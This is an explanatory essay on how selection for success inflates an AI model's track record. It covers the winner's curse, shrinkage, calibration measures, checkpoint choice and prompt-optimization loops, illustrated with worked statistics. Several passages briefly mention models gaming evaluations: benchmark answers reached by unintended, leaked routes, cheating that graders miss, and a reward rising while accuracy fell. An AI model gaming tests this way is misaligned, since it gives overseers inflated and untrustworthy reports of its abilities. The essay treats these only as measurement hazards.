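# How a trained model should interpret its own track record, given that it was selected for success

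## Trained models, selection and track records

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Suppose a company tests an agent on 20 tasks and deploys it because it completes 18. A user then gives the agent a new task of the same kind and asks how likely it is to succeed.

If an agent was deployed after completing 18 of 20 test tasks, 90% is probably too high an estimate of its long-run success rate. Luck can change the result of such a small test considerably. An agent that completes 80% of such tasks in the long run will still complete 18 or more out of 20 about one time in five. Good and bad luck would even out across all the agents that companies test, but users only meet the ones that companies deploy. Because companies use the same test to choose which agents to deploy, and would have rejected one that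 completed only 14 tasks, deployed agents' scores are more likely to reflect good luck than bad.

The record is still strong evidence. An agent that succeeds half the time gets at least 18 out of 20 about once in 5,000 tests, so the user can ignore that possibility unless the company tried a huge number of agents. The question is how far a trained model should discount its *track record*, meaning the past results it can consult or be told of, when good results are the reason it is in use. Statisticians call part of this problem the *winner's curse*, in which the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of whatever earned it, by an amount that depends on the noise and the competition. Philosophers study a broader family of cases, *observation selection effects*, in which the conditions needed for an observer to exist limit the evidence the observer can see.

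Survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed a filter, is an everyday relative of both. Michael Shermer, in Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality*, retells an example from the economist Gary Smith. For the business bestseller *Good to Great*, Jim Collins picked 11 companies out of 1,435 because their shares had beaten the market over 40 years, then looked for what they had in common. From 2001 through 2012, six of the 11 did worse than the market.

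### Where success selects

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, draws one, and repeats. The same question can therefore produce a different attempt each time. Developers first fit the weights to an enormous body of text, then make the model useful through post-training. *Selection* begins in post-training, and consists of steps that keep or strengthen whatever scored well and drop or weaken the rest.

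Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which is graded trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a typical version. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked the answers. The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update to the weights then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. If all 16 succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts in total. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

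A cruder method lets the model attempt many tasks, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for training agents. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) kept only 221 of 1,320 episodes in the first round. After a second round, scores on 200 test scenarios had risen by 5 points in one mode and 17 in another, though the 5-point gain could be noise. The filter also discards sound steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* checked 20 attempts by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones as mistakes. A model trained this way gets no practice material in which its own work goes wrong.

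Training also produces saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and usually only one is used further. *PragReST* (2026), a project on teaching models to grasp implied meaning, saved a copy after every update. It graded each copy on a separate *selection set* of questions, using the same automatic judge that had supplied the training reward, and kept the top scorer. One option in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) is to store only the best-scoring copy so far and discard the rest. It is doubtful how much this kind of selection helps. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used half the test questions to pick the top copy from each of 75 training runs. The chosen copies beat the runs' final copies by 1.33 percentage points on that half and by 0.05 on the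 other.

A developer then has to decide what to release, typically from several variants of similar overall quality, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. To test the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. A company free to publish only the better result would have gained 17 points over the worse one, even though the models were identical.

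High scores don't always decide a release. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 after evaluating its safety as well as its capabilities. It deployed Claude Opus 4.6 even though some kinds of misaligned behavior had increased, because none had increased enough to change the assessment. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model's capabilities had jumped. A deployed model can therefore infer that it met some standard, but not that it scored highest among the candidates.

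### Picking a winner and changing a model

Choosing among finished checkpoints or variants doesn't change how good any of them is. The company will tend to get one of the better candidates if they differ in quality, but if they are equally good, the winner is just the luckiest. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, by contrast, change the weights, so the resulting model may do better even on *fresh tasks*, those used neither to train nor to select it.

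*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes an experiment in which real skill arose in this way. The researchers taught a small model to solve puzzles in an invented arithmetic. One version learned to work forward from the starting value, another learned to work backward from the result, and a third saw both methods, assigned to problems at random. All three then went through reinforcement learning on harder problems. On problems held out of training, the single-method versions stalled at about 60% and 50%. The third passed 95% because it had learned which method suits which problem, though it gained no new method. This was selection too, but among strategies inside one model, and it gave the model an ability it had lacked.

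Reinforcement learning needs some success to learn from. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models that could reliably carry out every step of a composite task sometimes failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Partial credit can solve this problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that solved one competition problem 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right final answer raised that rate to 10.2%, while rewarding the intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%. The gain is real, but the model had trained on that problem, so the 92.2% is weak evidence of how well it would do on others.

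Training can also reinforce answers that were rewarded by chance. Clay and colleagues gave a model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its wording became slightly more certain. Another model, which had a strong leaning towards correct mathematics, improved under similar treatment. Random rewards strengthened whatever each model was already likely to produce.

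The agent with 18 out of 20 has probably been both trained and selected. Training gave it most of its skill. The final choice among candidates may have raised its score a few points above what its skill would explain.

### What a model can know of its record

The model has no memory of its training. Each reward adjusted its weights slightly, but the weights contain no list of rewards that the model could look up. Such a list might mislead it anyway. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

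Published scores are easier to find. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic refers readers to the capabilities section of its system card, the document that accompanies a release. But developers measure these scores on the finished model, so its training text cannot contain them. The model can get them only through a web search or from a person who supplies them. Scores also change after publication. Anthropic lowered one Sonnet 4.6 result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 82.62% to 82.07% after a better check flagged 11 answers reached by unintended routes. When the model tried those questions again with the leaks removed, only five answers were still correct.

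A model reads logs of earlier tasks in its context, the text it is currently processing. Some systems also have a memory, which in practice means notes that software saves and later pastes into the context. The model would see the figure of 18 out of 20 in one of these two ways. Whoever designs the memory decides what it stores, and if it stored only the solutions that worked, the model would see a record with no failures.

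The last item on the record is that the model has caused no disaster that it knows of. No document needs to state this, because the model infers it from being in service and finding no reports of one. But a bad enough disaster would probably have ended its service, and the model would then not be there to look for reports.

### Measuring self-assessment

The agent gives the user a probability, which can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so claims made at 80% come true 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which the average predicted probability of success exceeds the actual success rate.

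In an invented example, an agent attempts eight tasks. It gives four of them a 90% chance of success and completes three. It gives the other four a 40% chance and completes two. Its average prediction is 65% and its success rate is 62.5%, so it is overconfident by only 2.5 points overall. This figure looks excellent only because two larger errors nearly cancel. The agent's predictions are 15 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second.

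*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups predictions of similar probability, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Because the gaps are absolute, overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another. Here the ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.125. The measure needs far more than eight tasks to be informative. A group of four can only have a success rate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so even perfectly calibrated predictions of 90% would leave a gap.

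The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. At 90%, each success adds 0.01 to the total and the failure adds 0.81. At 40%, each success adds 0.36 and each failure adds 0.16. The total is 1.88, so the average over eight tasks is 0.235. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher prediction, with ties counted as half. Five successes and three failures make 15 pairs. If six are in the right order, two are in the wrong order and seven are tied, the AUROC is 9.5 / 15 = 0.63. Chance gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

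Other predictions for the same eight tasks show how the measures come apart.

| Predictions | Average prediction minus success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for four tasks, 40% for four | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.235 | 0.63 |
| 90% for every task | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.310 | 0.50 |
| 62.5% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 75% for the first four, 50% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.63 |

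The second row is the agent that predicts 90% for every task because that is the success rate in its record. Correcting that number for selection could at best match the third row's score, because a single number for every task can't separate the tasks that will succeed from those that won't. The first row's predictions partly separate them, but their Brier score is no better than the third row's because the probabilities are so poorly calibrated. The fourth row keeps the first row's ordering of tasks and corrects the probabilities using the actual outcomes, which an agent wouldn't have when making its predictions.

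### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1:3, one chance for against three against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false.

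Suppose one agent in four is strong and the rest are weak, and strong agents pass a test 80% of the time while weak ones pass 40% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so it moves the odds that an agent is strong from 1:3 to 2:3, raising the probability from 25% to 40%. A second, independent pass moves the odds to 4:3, a probability of about 57%.

The probabilities in the likelihood ratio have to reflect how the evidence was produced. Suppose the tester reran the test until the agent passed and reported only the pass. A weak agent would eventually have passed too, so the report is equally likely whether the agent is strong or weak. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1:3.

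## Why a winner's score overstates its skill

The winner's curse can occur even when every score is unbiased, meaning right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best score is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The best score averages 0.85, so a person who picks the top option and trusts its score overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

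The gap grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For example, if three agents each complete 80% of tasks in the long run, and each takes a 20-task test, the best of the three scores will average about 87%.

A short proof shows that the effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The pick is the option with the highest score, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The pick's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The pick's error (its score minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Which option is best doesn't depend on the scores, so the best option's error averages zero, and the pick's error must average zero or more. It averages exactly zero only in special cases, such as when one option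 is so far ahead that it always wins.

Real differences between options reduce the overstatement, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They simulated the choice with three evenly spaced true values and reported an average overstatement of 0.22 when the spacing was one standard deviation of the error, and 0.05 when it was two. The simulation contained a mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) raised these numbers to 0.54 and 0.21 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The uncorrected numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

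### The general formula

Developers rarely know exactly how much their candidates differ in skill, but they can often estimate it. Suppose that skill is normally distributed among candidates with mean μ and variance s², and that each score adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance e². The scores then have variance σ² = s² + e², and differences in skill account for a share h² = s² / σ² of that variance. The expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, written κ_K, is 0.85 for three draws and 1.77 for 16.

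The scores are K draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the top score will average μ + σ × κ_K.

A candidate that scores x has an expected skill of μ + h² × (x − μ), where μ is the group's mean score and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. If half the variance is noise, then on average half of any candidate's lead over the group mean is luck. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. Animal breeders, who call h² heritability, use the same calculation to predict how much of selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

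Applying this to the winner gives an expected skill of μ + h² × σ × κ_K. Subtracting that from the expected top score leaves

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K

If 16 candidates have an average skill of 0, a skill variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, then σ is 1.41 and h² is one half. The top score will average 2.50, but the winner's true skill will average 1.25. Selection is still worthwhile, since choosing a candidate at random would give an average skill of 0, and always choosing the most skilled candidate would give only 1.77.

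The formula also applies to the agent that scored 18 out of 20. Suppose a company tests four candidates whose long-run success rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On 20 tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so h² is only 0.10. Over many such selections, the winner will score about 90% on average, or 18 out of 20, and its true success rate will average 81%. If the company used 320 tasks, the noise would fall to 2.2 points and h² would rise to 0.64. The winner would then average 83.9% on the test and 82.5% in the long run. The longer test reduces the average overstatement from about 9 points to 1.4, and it also picks a better agent on average.

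Errors that all candidates share, such as the boost from an unusually easy set of test tasks, don't contribute to the curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, picking the higher estimate adds no bias. The winner's score can still be badly wrong, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

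A developer who has all the scores can also see how close the contest was. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) constructs a confidence interval for the winner's true performance. The method computes ranges that are likely to hold for all candidates at once, with the most precision for those near the top, and then takes the winner's range. This interval extends further below the winning score than above it. If the winner is far ahead, the interval is nearly the same as it would be without selection. A user who has only the winner's score can't make this correction.

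### The same error inside one agent

An agent also selects when it chooses among its own plans. Suppose it drafts ten plans that each have a 60% chance of success, and its estimates of those chances have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 75%. If the agent carries out the plan with the highest estimate, it will be overconfident about that plan by about 15 points on average, even though its estimates are right on average across all ten.

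Researchers call this *maximization bias* when it occurs in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. To update the estimate for one action, the algorithm adds the reward it just received to the highest estimate for the next available actions. It uses the same estimates to pick the next action and to value it, so it is more likely to use an estimate that is too high by luck. The error spreads backwards to the estimates for earlier actions.

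Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower limit for this effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. Suppose m actions are equally good and the estimates are right on average across them, with a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate must then exceed the true value by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, this limit is one third. The actual overstatement is usually larger and grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, it averages one third for two actions and 0.82 for ten. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a neural network version of Q-learning on Atari video games, its value estimates ended up well above the rewards it then earned. In two games where the gap was extreme, scores fell when the overestimation began.

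Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, learns two sets of values from separate experience. It uses one set to choose an action and the other to estimate that action's value. Errors in the second set don't affect the choice, so they are as likely to be negative as positive. Under suitable assumptions, the method slightly underestimates the value of the best action, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021). This happens because the action chosen using the first set sometimes isn't the best one, and the second set is then used to estimate the value of that action. The chosen action's value is still the right quantity for an agent that has to predict how well its chosen plan will work.

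The two sets have to be independent for this to work. In the 2015 version, the second set was an older copy of the same network. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the copy's errors resemble the original's, so some overestimation persists. They trained two sets of values on different samples of experience, which reduced the overestimation further and gave better results on 47 of 57 Atari games. A language model that rates its plan a second time would likewise learn little if both ratings contained the same mistakes.

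Smith and Winkler proposed a different remedy, correcting the ratings before choosing. If each rating is a proper Bayesian estimate, which combines the evidence with what was known beforehand, picking the highest one causes no overstatement. In the example of the ten plans, an agent that knew such plans all succeed 60% of the time would adjust every rating to 60%. The original ratings were unbiased but not calibrated, because plans rated at 75% succeeded only 60% of the time. As Ben-Haim notes, the difficulty is getting the prior probabilities.

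People with different priors can reason correctly, without wishful thinking, and still be overoptimistic. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) studies agents who start with different beliefs and choose the action they consider most likely to succeed. Each is more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate. For the same reason, they credit successes to their own choices and blame failures on outside causes. *Skill or Luck?*, an earlier working paper by Van den Steen, compares these agents with an outsider, who attributes their successes less to skill and their failures less to bad luck than they do.

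This could distort how an agent reads its own log. Suppose, as an invented example, that an outage ruins 20% of tasks. On the rest, the agent believes its plan works 90% of the time, while an outsider believes it works 70% of the time. The agent therefore expects 28% of all tasks to fail, and the outsider expects 44%. After a failure whose cause neither can see, the agent should put the probability of an outage at 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%, and the outsider should put it at 0.20 / 0.44, or 45%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the failure lowers the agent's opinion of the plan less than the outsider's.

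### Loops that keep whatever scores better

A model can also select among versions of its own instructions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this in a large set of experiments with small open models from the Qwen family. Each model started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program scored each version on a selection set and replaced the current instruction if the best new one scored higher. Most runs lasted 20 rounds and used the same selection set throughout. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and the GSM8K word problems. Another 600 items, which were not used for selection, showed how good the instructions really were.

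Most of the rewrites made the instruction worse. On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first round's rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction, depending on the model. In later rounds, only 4 to 39% of rewrites helped, and on average they lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

When most proposals are harmful, accepting only those that appear to help adds to the overstatement. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will still look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop will record an average gain of 2.6 points while its accuracy falls by 5.

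Hu and Tang tested the formula by choosing the best rewrite in each round on a small set of items and checking it on others. They counted only the noise that differed between rewrites, because every rewrite competed against the same current instruction on the same items. The formula predicts what fraction of the winner's measured lead over its round's average is real. Its predictions were off by 0.064 on average, and by 0.034 when Hu and Tang used the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal distribution. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real.

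They then ran a larger study with a plan fixed in advance and eight runs per condition. The table gives the average real gain over the starting instruction, measured on the held-out items. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. All numbers are percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
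|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. A log can show improvement even when real accuracy falls. In the Banking77 loops, scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not detectably on GSM8K.

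The formula assumes fresh items for every selection, but these loops reused theirs. For rewrites accepted in the first round, when the selection set was still unused, a version of the formula that accounts for the acceptance rule predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items. The actual average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points. Rewrites accepted later, against an instruction that had already won on the same items, overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted for fresh items. One possible reason is that the current instruction's lucky score was harder for challengers to beat. Inflation still accumulated, from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

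### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules. The first accepted a rewrite only if its improvement was statistically significant. The second, select-then-confirm, chose the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. The third used pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites tend to be, shrank the measured gains accordingly, and accepted a rewrite only if it still looked like an improvement.

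None of the alternatives reliably beat the simple rule over a whole run. With 16 items, shrinkage ended 2.1 points behind and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though either difference could be chance. The significance test lowered the TREC score by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. It accepted only three rewrites in those 16 runs, so it blocked the large early improvements along with the harmful changes.

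The shrinkage rule did help with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the simple rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the shrinkage rule raised it by 0.28. This advantage may have disappeared in full runs because the current instruction's inflated score already made it hard for weak rewrites to replace it. A small side experiment fits this explanation, though Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause. In three runs that drew a new selection set every round, the simple rule accepted about twice as many rewrites as in three runs that reused one set, but real accuracy rose by 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

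### Newer models and prompt optimizers

The same problem appeared when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, tried to improve an already competent instruction. Hu and Tang also tested two widely available tools that search for better instructions. GEPA uses a model's comments on failures to write new instructions, then returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which is its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed batch of instructions and searches among them. Each cell below gives the gain measured on the selection set, then the real gain on the held-out items.

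| Method and task | 16 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

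GEPA's real gains were about the same for both set sizes, because scoring candidates on a small set uses less of the budget and leaves more for searching. In longer runs with equal budgets, GEPA assembled 91 candidates with 16 items and only 9 with 256. However, validation scores from the smaller set were much less accurate. These results don't undermine GEPA's published gains, which were measured on separate test sets.

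Hu and Tang's best remedy was to score the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used for selection. With 16 selection items, this took about a tenth as much computation as scoring the candidates. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred items. Shrinking the gains using the loop's own data required no extra scoring and removed most of the average bias, but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. The experiments covered instructions for short classification and arithmetic tasks, but not agents, programming or changes to a model's weights, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

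### When fresh data repeats the error

Fresh data removes the winner's curse if the errors are random, but it may not help if a flawed model estimates the results, because the model can repeat its mistake on the new data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies organizations that use predictive models both to choose a policy and to estimate how well it will work. A common safeguard is sample splitting, in which one half of the data trains the model that chooses and the other half trains the model that evaluates.

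Their simplest example has a dose between 0 and 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops steeply back to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well at almost every dose, with a typical error of about 6 points, but it misses the drop. The analyst then chooses the dose with the highest predicted benefit, which is 1, where the line is badly wrong. It predicts a benefit of 99.5, but the real benefit is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half produces the same line and the same prediction. The model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters can match reality.

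A model flexible enough to represent the true relationship may still have this problem if its training method favors moderate estimates when data are scarce. Suppose almost all refugees in the historical data went to city B, and the more educated ones found work more often. The data barely show whether education helps everywhere or only in city B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect about equally between the two explanations. If education helps everywhere, the model will wrongly predict a gain from sending educated refugees to B and the others elsewhere. A model trained on a second sample of the same kind would make nearly the same error.

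Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee placement across 43 American locations, with outcomes set so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. Model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75% using such methods. Those gains could still be real, and one of the research teams responded to the criticism by estimating its gains without model predictions. But of the 55 relevant papers that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with the same vulnerable method.

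A language model's track record has the same weakness if an automatic judge supplies the scores. PragReST, for example, used one judge both to reward the model and to choose the checkpoint. If such a judge overrates long answers, training and selection will both favor them, and the judge will overrate them again on fresh tasks. Cheating that the grader misses can inflate scores in a similar way. To find such errors, a developer has to check some results another way, such as by running the code or asking people to grade the answers.

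## Whether the number of rejected candidates matters

The average overstatement of a winning score grows with the number of candidates. But Bayesian reasoning doesn't always support discounting the score of a model chosen from 2,000 candidates more than that of a model chosen from two, as the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, here the distribution of skill expected before seeing any scores. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes Dawid's conclusion that the result is the same for any quantity, "whether it was chosen in advance or selected in the light of the data".

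If this always held, a deployed model could ignore the number of rejected candidates, which it usually cannot find out. Whether it holds depends on what the candidates have in common.

### A known distribution of skill

In the earlier example, candidates' skills were independent with a mean of 0, and skill and noise each had a variance of 1. A candidate that scores 2.5 then has an expected skill of 1.25.

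Learning that this candidate won leaves its expected skill at 1.25, whether there were 2 candidates or 2,000. With a score of 2.5, it wins if every rival scores below 2.5. The probability of that depends on the number of rivals but not on the candidate's own skill, because its score is already fixed. The win is therefore equally probable whether the candidate is strong or lucky, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Seeing the rivals' scores makes no difference either, since they are independent of the winner's skill.

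This is consistent with the winner's curse, because more rivals make high winning scores more common without changing what a given score implies. A lone candidate's score is right on average, but a lone candidate that scores 2.5 has probably been just as lucky as a winner with that score. Likewise, the agent that completed 18 of 20 tasks has an expected success rate of about 81% whether it beat three rivals or thirty, if the company is right about how skill varies among its candidates.

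Senn illustrated the result by simulating groups of ten drug compounds. The noise in their scores had four times the variance of their true effects. Senn picked a compound at random in 500 runs and the top scorer in another 500. Each extra point of score went with 0.19 points of true effect for the random picks and 0.20 for the top scorers. The theoretical value was 0.20 for both.

The proof relies heavily on knowing the distribution of skill. With 2,000 candidates, the top score should average about 4.9, and the chance that nobody scores above 2.5 is roughly 1 in 10³⁴. A top score of 2.5 would normally lead us to conclude that the candidates were worse than expected, but a Bayesian who is certain that the mean skill is 0 can't conclude this and still estimates the winner's skill at 1.25. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains that such a prior is equivalent to having already seen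 thousands of treatments, each measured with an enormous sample, so the few rivals in the current experiment add almost no information.

### What the candidates share

A developer trying a new *recipe*, the training procedure that all the candidates share, doesn't know in advance how good the average candidate will be. Suppose the average skill is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, individual skills vary around it with variance 1, and the noise variance is still 1. Skill now accounts for two thirds of the variance in a lone candidate's score, so a score of 2.5 implies an expected skill of 1.67.

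If the candidate is the best of 16 and the other scores are hidden, the win is evidence about the recipe. With a recipe average of 1, all 15 rivals would score below 2.5 only 10% of the time. With an average of 0, they would do so 55% of the time. The probability of each possible average φ is therefore proportional to

(prior density of φ) × (density of a score of 2.5, given φ) × (probability that one rival scores below 2.5, given φ)¹⁵

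Numerical integration gives an expected φ of 0.04, compared with 0.83 for a lone candidate. The winner's expected skill is 1.27, halfway between φ and its score.

Candidates can also share a test of unknown difficulty. Suppose the recipe is known, and the test's difficulty shifts every score by the same random amount, with variance 1. For a given winning score, more rivals then make the winner look better. If the winner scored 2.5 and none of 15 rivals beat that, the test was probably not easy, so the winner deserves more credit for its score.

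Finally, the "candidates" may be repeated runs of a single model, with the developer reporting the best one. Senn describes the medical equivalent, in which an experimenter splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten samples and reports the highest average. Every run depends on the same skill, so knowing that no other run did better gives direct evidence about that skill.

The table gives the expected skill implied by a top score of 2.5 when the other scores are hidden.

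| Candidates or runs | Separate candidates, recipe and test known | Separate candidates, recipe unknown | Separate candidates, test difficulty unknown | Best run of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 2.26 | −0.84 |

*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives an exact formula for the winner's expected skill when candidates share both skill and noise. Ignoring the win overstates the winner's skill if candidates share a larger proportion of their skill variance than of their noise variance, understates it if they share a larger proportion of their noise variance, and makes no difference if the proportions are equal. In Senn's simulation with a shared component of skill, a compound that scored 3.25 would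 have an expected effect of 0.65 if it had been picked at random, but Lu and Deng's formula gives 0.40 if it was the best of ten.

The number of candidates matters most when we know nothing about the recipe beforehand, so every recipe average is equally plausible. The right correction is then to subtract the average overstatement given by the general formula, (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K. A score of 2.5 implies a skill of 2.5 for a lone candidate and 0.73 for the best of 100.

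A developer who can see all the scores doesn't need to correct for the win, because the scores already show how good the recipe is. If the 16 scores average 1, the best estimate of the recipe's average is 0.89, and a winner with a score of 2.5 has an expected skill of 1.69. If they average −1, a winner with the same score has an expected skill of 0.81. Dawid's result still holds, since a Bayesian who has all the data learns nothing more from being told who won. It fails only for someone who sees the winning score alone and treats it like any other score.

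### Trying another candidate or testing the same one again

Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, show how much an inference depends on what happens after a bad result. In their example, a statistician hears about a drug experiment only if at most one of 20 patients had an adverse reaction. The statistician initially considers every reaction rate equally likely, then hears about an experiment with exactly one reaction.

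If each experiment used a different dose with its own reaction rate, the statistician can ignore the selection, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from 1% to 24%. But if the experimenter kept repeating the same dose until at most one patient reacted, the interval runs from 6% to 98%. Even a dangerous dose would eventually produce such a result, so the report is almost no evidence about safety. It slightly raises the estimated rate above the prior estimate, because a safe dose would more often have produced no reactions.

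The same numbers apply to an agent's failure rate if its developer reports only tests with at least 19 successes out of 20. A score of 19 is good evidence if the developer replaced each agent that fell short with an unrelated one, but nearly useless if the developer retested one agent until it reached 19. Neighboring checkpoints from one training run are often almost the same model, so choosing among them can be nearly the same as retesting one agent.

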